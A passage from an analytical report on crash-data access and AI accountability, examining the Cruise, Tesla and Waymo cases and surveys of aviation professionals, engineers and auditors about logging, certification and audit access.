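According to the DMV's suspension order, which CPUC (2023) reproduces, the footage ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full version, but a forensic check couldn't establish which file it was. The DMV learned about the dragging from NHTSA, according to CalMatters (2023).

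Cruise's written reports were a separate failure. NHTSA's crash reporting order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and its ten-day report. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing these reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested.

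### What the outside review concluded

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Senior managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the first impact. Well into the afternoon of October 3, Cruise was still showing journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

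The review harshly criticized the company's competence but was more lenient about its motives. It found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on October 3. But the reviewers had Cruise and GM as clients and didn't interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), a comment by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's.

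Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. This account was more serious than Quinn Emanuel's, but it doesn't prove that the firm's finding on intent was wrong, because the charge concerned the written report and a company may admit an offence to avoid a trial. Still, that finding was the one most useful to the firm's clients, and the firm hadn't heard from the people Cruise was accused of misleading.

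The internal review still helped the authorities. Prosecutors cited its thoroughness and Cruise's decision to publish the findings as reasons for the settlement. California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, relied on the company's account more than critics wanted. SFist (2024) reports that state regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation.

Cruise faced these penalties:

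- The DMV suspended its permits for driverless cars on October 24, 2023.
- The utilities commission fined it $112,500 in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) explains that this was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise withheld information.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required regular reports on the company's operations, software updates and traffic violations.
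- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 fine and can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement.

Cruise's fines add up to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by GM. Losing its permits was probably a much stronger deterrent. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and GM ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

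Better recording wouldn't have solved Cruise's problem, because a manufacturer can store a recording in crash-resistant form, as UN Regulation 157 requires, and still show officials only part of it. The DMV would have benefited from a simple rule that every crash video must come with the start and end times of the original recording and the time the car finally came to rest. Officials could then have seen that a clip was incomplete, even if the connection failed. An even better rule would require the company to send the whole file to every responsible agency before the first meeting.

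### Tesla in Florida

The Tesla case involved a driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise at all times. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

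Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the two sides spent years arguing over data from the car. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a file about the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla later said it didn't have the data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker who specialises in Tesla's systems, and he found the data on a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla then located the file on its own servers, about five years after the crash.

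Tesla denies hiding anything. Its trial lawyer said that the company hadn't realised it had the file and had handled the matter clumsily. Even if that is true, Tesla's record-keeping is a concern. If Tesla couldn't find its own crash file, the victims' lawyers had little hope of finding it without someone who could read the car's memory.

The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not braked or warned McGee in time. They also argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Their lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla answered that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and wasn't watching the road. The company said that no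 car made in 2019 or since would have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury didn't have to explain that sum, so nobody can tell how much the missing data influenced it.

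Tesla's lawyers asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the $243 million verdict (Fortune, 2025). She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending and argues that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to reverse the judgment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the verdict stands, the three states want the punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million.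 None of these requests would change the rules on who may see crash data.

### The audits Waymo commissioned

Waymo, the robotaxi company, had outsiders examine parts of its safety work before a crash or a court forced it to. In November 2025 it announced the results of audits by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. One audit covered remote assistance, in which staff respond to requests for help that a car sends when its software can't confidently determine how to proceed. Such an audit can establish whether the staff have suitable training and instructions, but not how the cars will behave when the software makes a wrong decision with high confidence.

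Waymo chose the auditor and decided what to publish. The findings may still be true, but outsiders have less information for judging them than they had in the Uber investigation, where the NTSB published a detailed timeline and much of its evidence.

A fault that became known the same autumn shows the limits of such audits. Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses that had stopped for children. By late November the school district had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and recalled the software in December. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

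The district could find these violations without Waymo's logs because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Waymo's data would still be needed to explain why the software failed, but the company couldn't control whether anyone learned of the failures. Radar recordings could give an aviation authority a similar independent check, since they would show how close two aircraft came even if the maker of the air traffic adviser disclosed nothing.

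### How soon outsiders could read the records

| Case | Who held the record | Who could read it | When outsiders had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber | Uber, and federal investigators with its help | In time for first findings after about two months |
| Cruise | Cruise | Anyone with the full video | The day after the crash for NHTSA and the city agencies; 11 days after it for the DMV |
| Tesla | Tesla, with another copy in the car's memory | Tesla, and later the plaintiffs' specialist | After about five years |
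| Waymo's school bus violations | Waymo had its own logs; the school district had video | Anyone with the bus video | As soon as the district checked its cameras |

The differences came from who was seeking the evidence more than from how much the cars recorded. Uber faced a federal agency that can compel companies to hand over evidence and has staff who can analyse it. The Florida plaintiffs had to request data through a court, which is difficult when the other side says the data don't exist.

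Companies could make such requests easier by providing an inventory after every serious event. It would list each file the system created, when it was created, where it was sent and when any copy was deleted. An inventory reveals no trade secrets, and a police officer could read it without special software. With one, the victims' lawyers in the Tesla case would have known in 2019 which file to ask for.

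## What aviation staff, engineers and auditors report

People who build, use and audit AI systems can describe problems that crash investigations haven't covered, including some that haven't yet hurt anyone. But surveys and interviews record these people's opinions, not how their systems perform, and most of the respondents below volunteered or came from the researchers' own networks.

### EASA's survey

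*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey in which 231 aviation professionals with some link to AI judged eight imagined uses of the technology. EASA recruited them through its AI community and online channels over three weeks, ending in January 2024. More than three-quarters were senior staff with over ten years' experience. *Sector Specialists Wary About AI Impact, EASA Survey Reveals* (Dron) dates the report's release to September 4, 2025, about 20 months after the answers were collected.

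Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The average across all eight scenarios was 4.4, just above the scale's midpoint of 4. Berlenga treats this average as slightly positive but gives the midpoint as 3.5, which makes respondents seem further from neutral than they were. An AI system that assigns airlines to terminals scored highest, at 4.88. The table shows five scenarios that relate more closely to safety.

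| Scenario | Average score | Would accept | Would not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alongside an AI air traffic controller | 4.71 | 58% | 20% |
| AI that breaks off a landing unless the pilot overrides it | 4.46 | 50% | 34% |
| AI that checks radio calls for misunderstandings, but works less well for some voices | 4.43 | 45% | 29% |
| AI that monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of overload | 4.18 | 52% | 35% |
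| Taking over after an AI controller fails | 3.62 | 33% | 49% |

The last scenario is set in 2035. An AI system keeps aircraft apart, and a human controller has to step in about once a year. Then a cyberattack disables the system in heavy traffic. Respondents rated their own readiness to take over, and 53% felt uncomfortable with their skills even though the scenario included simulator training every three months. This is a reason not to assume that a person can serve as the backup. But the survey doesn't give the number of respondents who were controllers, so many were probably guessing about a job they had never done.

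EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a summary of the survey, highlights that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario. In the full results, the figure is 171 of 231, or 74%. Respondents were less hostile than this suggests, because each had eight chances to object. If each scenario had put off a random 15% of respondents, 73% would have rejected at least one.

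The answers about personal data are more useful for designing decision logs. In the radio scenario, 62% were comfortable with an AI system listening to their conversations, but only 45% trusted that data about their performance would stay private. For the body sensors, 37% trusted that this data would stay private and 44% did not. One respondent predicted that the monitoring would stop immediately if pilots knew their employer could use the data against them. The response times in the air traffic adviser's log could raise the same fear.

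Respondents were much surer about regulation. Depending on the scenario, between 80% and 98% wanted rules, and more than half of those who named an overseer chose EASA. That preference isn't surprising, because EASA had recruited respondents partly from its own community. The questions also covered only whether to regulate, not how, so manufacturers and pilots could both have answered yes even though they disagree about what "the same standards" for AI should mean.

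### Who answers for the AI controller

One scenario closely resembles the near miss in the adviser example. An AI controller directs aircraft in a sector by itself, while a human colleague coordinates traffic entering and leaving the sector. The AI fails and two aircraft come too close to each other, without further consequences. Berlenga asked who should be held responsible, and then who should be held accountable.

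| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that runs air traffic control | 34% | 39% |
| The AI's designer | 23% | 13% |
| The authority that approved or oversees it | 16% | 27% |
| The AI's manufacturer | 15% | 15% |
| The human controller | 13% | 6% |

Berlenga emphasises that the organisation using the AI came first on both questions. That ranking depends partly on the list of answers, which counted the AI's designer and manufacturer separately. Together, they got 38% of the votes for responsibility, more than the air traffic organisation. Respondents could choose only one party, and several commented that the parties should share the blame.

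EASA says accountability stays with the person at Levels 1 and 2. The AI controller would be Level 2 or 3, depending on how closely the human supervised it. If it counts as Level 2, hardly any respondents agreed with EASA. However, in the question, the AI's failure had caused the incident and keeping aircraft apart wasn't the human's job. In the invented adviser example, the controller accepted the turn and radioed it to the crew, so the same respondents might have judged that controller more harshly. One respondent feared "that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

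Berlenga says the question needs more work in the next issue of EASA's Concept Paper. EASA also plans a second survey, this time of the general public.

### Six interviews about certification

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, combines a review of standards with six interviews. The researchers chose the interviewees through professional networks:

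- an avionics engineer on military aircraft programmes
- a specialist in certifying software and electronics
- a system safety practitioner
- a project manager responsible for checking and testing
- an academic who studies AI in aerospace
- a machine learning engineer

They had about 8 to 25 years' experience. None of the six roles was at a regulator or an airline, which matters because the main gap they described arises after approval.

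All six interviewees said that existing standards assume predictable behaviour and give no specific guidance for AI that adapts. They described a lack of oversight once a system is in use, and wanted continuous checks or renewed certification for models that learn. One proposed an "assurance auditor" who would keep examining the system. Another wanted to begin with models that stay fixed after training. The interviewees also mentioned a shortage of verification tools and of people who understand both AI and safety engineering. Some project leaders reportedly avoid AI altogether because conventional logic is easier to certify.

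Agreement among six people is weak evidence about a profession. If 39% of engineers disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance that six picked at random would all agree. These six weren't a random sample, and the interview guide included a question on how current standards "address (or fail to address)" AI.

The study proposes a framework for the whole life of a system. Parts that contain machine learning follow their own development track, with checks on the data and the model, and the resulting evidence goes into the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. After approval, monitoring continues at three levels. The first covers drift in the model and its data, the second has people watch the system and intervene, and the third covers trends across a fleet. A problem at any level can lead to retraining, a design change or a report to the regulator.

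This framework addresses the interviewees' call for checks after approval, but much of it comes from existing standards and research. The researchers had already identified the main themes in those documents and used the interviews to extend them. They say that any future framework must state who monitors operations, but they don't name anyone in their description of the three levels. The levels also include no explicit measure of how people use the system. In the adviser example, controllers' heavier reliance added more uncaught errors than drift did, and that reliance could go unnoticed under this framework.

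Nobody has yet tried the framework in service. The study calls it conceptual and leaves pilot projects to later research.

### How staff treat the records

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of record-keeping, surveyed 100 people who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. They were selected from 400 people with software development experience who were screened through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Most had no more than five years' experience, and many worked in fields such as commerce and finance, so the results may not apply to control rooms.

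Most respondents (87%) said their organisation kept automatic records. Almost half (47%) said it used records to monitor or improve staff performance, which is what the aviation professionals feared. Twenty-three of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people "performing mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversing the changes after an audit. A hash chain with an outside copy would expose these changes.

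Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company's attempt to meet the AI Act's logging requirements. Two developers set up a tool that records what the company's language models do. An engineer said it had already helped with complaints, because customers often described errors incompletely. But the developers had to divide their time between this work and other projects, and the log still doesn't record who verifies results. Adding that would require changes to the login and logging systems and could create privacy problems. The Act requires this information only for certain systems, but someone investigating the adviser's near miss would need it.

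As with flight recorders, people are more likely to look after a log that helps them with their daily work.

### What auditors say they lack

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it. The interviewees worked at 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, government agencies and newsrooms. The researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals. Much of the auditing concerned online platforms and discrimination, not physical safety.

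Poor access to data was among the most frequent complaints. Some companies make auditors explain their plans before granting access, which gives the companies a chance to prepare. One auditor said that companies usually admit only people "who are willing to say nice things" about the technology, and wished for a way to force companies to hand over data. Some platforms had also begun charging high prices for data. A journalist, however, argued that inside access could be a trap and that studying a system's outputs from outside can reveal more.

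The auditors also wanted clearer standards. Some found existing checklists too vague, while others found them too focused on fairness. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. They also catalogued 390 auditing tools. Well over 100 helped measure a system's performance, but only two helped auditors communicate their results.

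*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that independent auditors lack legal protection against lawsuits. It also lists missing tools and standards, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation because it draws partly on the interviews by Ojewale and colleagues.

*Audit Cards* (2025) interviewed people who design AI evaluations, write reports on them or work on related policy. It identifies which interviewees made each point, so it is possible to count roughly how many did. The table combines these counts with those from the other studies.

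| Obstacle | Source | How many named it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that give no specific guidance for adaptive AI | *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* | All 6 |
| Employees who resist or evade record-keeping | Chappidi and colleagues | 23 of 100 |
| Missing, irrelevant or inconsistent records | Chappidi and colleagues | 16 of 100 |
| Privacy and consent rules that limit automatic records | Chappidi and colleagues | 10, in optional comments |
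| No formal way to judge an evaluator's quality | *Audit Cards* | 3 |
| Access that depends on the company's consent | *Audit Cards* | 2 |
| Poor access to data, high costs, no power to compel disclosure | Ojewale and colleagues | Not counted |

These numbers can't be used to rank the obstacles, because they come from studies with different participants and different questions. If ten people mention privacy unprompted, many more might have selected it from a list.

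Interviewers can also influence the answers. For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), researchers asked ten experts about complying with the AI Act, including recent audit findings and missing evidence. The interview outline had the researchers present their own idea for AI-assisted compliance checking near the start. Experts who have just heard a proposed solution may give more weight to the problems it would solve.

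Larger interview studies wouldn't necessarily produce better counts. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) interviewed people in banking, auditing and other fields about data quality, and stopped recruiting when the same themes kept coming up. This is a sensible way to find out which problems exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Many respondents also have something to gain. Compulsory access would create more work for auditors, and stricter certification would create more for safety engineers. Employees whose performance appears in a log have a reason to want less logging. The respondents' complaints may still be justified. Davis and colleagues point out that an international audit programme for medical devices gives regulators full access to the systems they audit, so trade secrets needn't rule out such access.

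### Opinions compared with accidents

The accident cases support the auditors' complaint about access. The victims' lawyers in the Tesla case and California's DMV in the Cruise case had to wait for data the companies already held. But access wouldn't have been enough in the Nimrod case, because the independent adviser hadn't read the manufacturer's reports. Auditors are less likely to tell an interviewer about that kind of failure than about a company withholding information.

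The cases also fit the engineers' concern about oversight after approval, but the remedy is less clear. Boeing and the FAA had known for years about the problem behind the lost door plug, so more monitoring would only have added to a list of faults that nobody had managed to fix.

Survey opinions and court outcomes differ most on who is to blame. Only 6% of EASA's respondents would have held the human controller accountable. After the Uber crash, the operator was the only person the criminal courts punished, and the Florida jury assigned Tesla just a third of the responsibility. Neither driver was watching the road as they should have been, so their cases differ from the survey's scenario. Still, a controller who expects the organisation to take the blame could be held responsible.

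Surveys are also a poor way to find missing records. Only 15% of respondents in Chappidi and colleagues' survey agreed that their organisation failed to record something it should. Before the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing's managers could also have reported no missing records for that aircraft's door plug, because nothing in its paperwork showed that anyone had opened it.

Researchers could measure outcomes more directly by asking about specific events. For example, they could ask an auditor how many of their last ten findings the company fixed, and how many of those problems had returned by the next audit. They could then check a random sample of the answers against the audit files.
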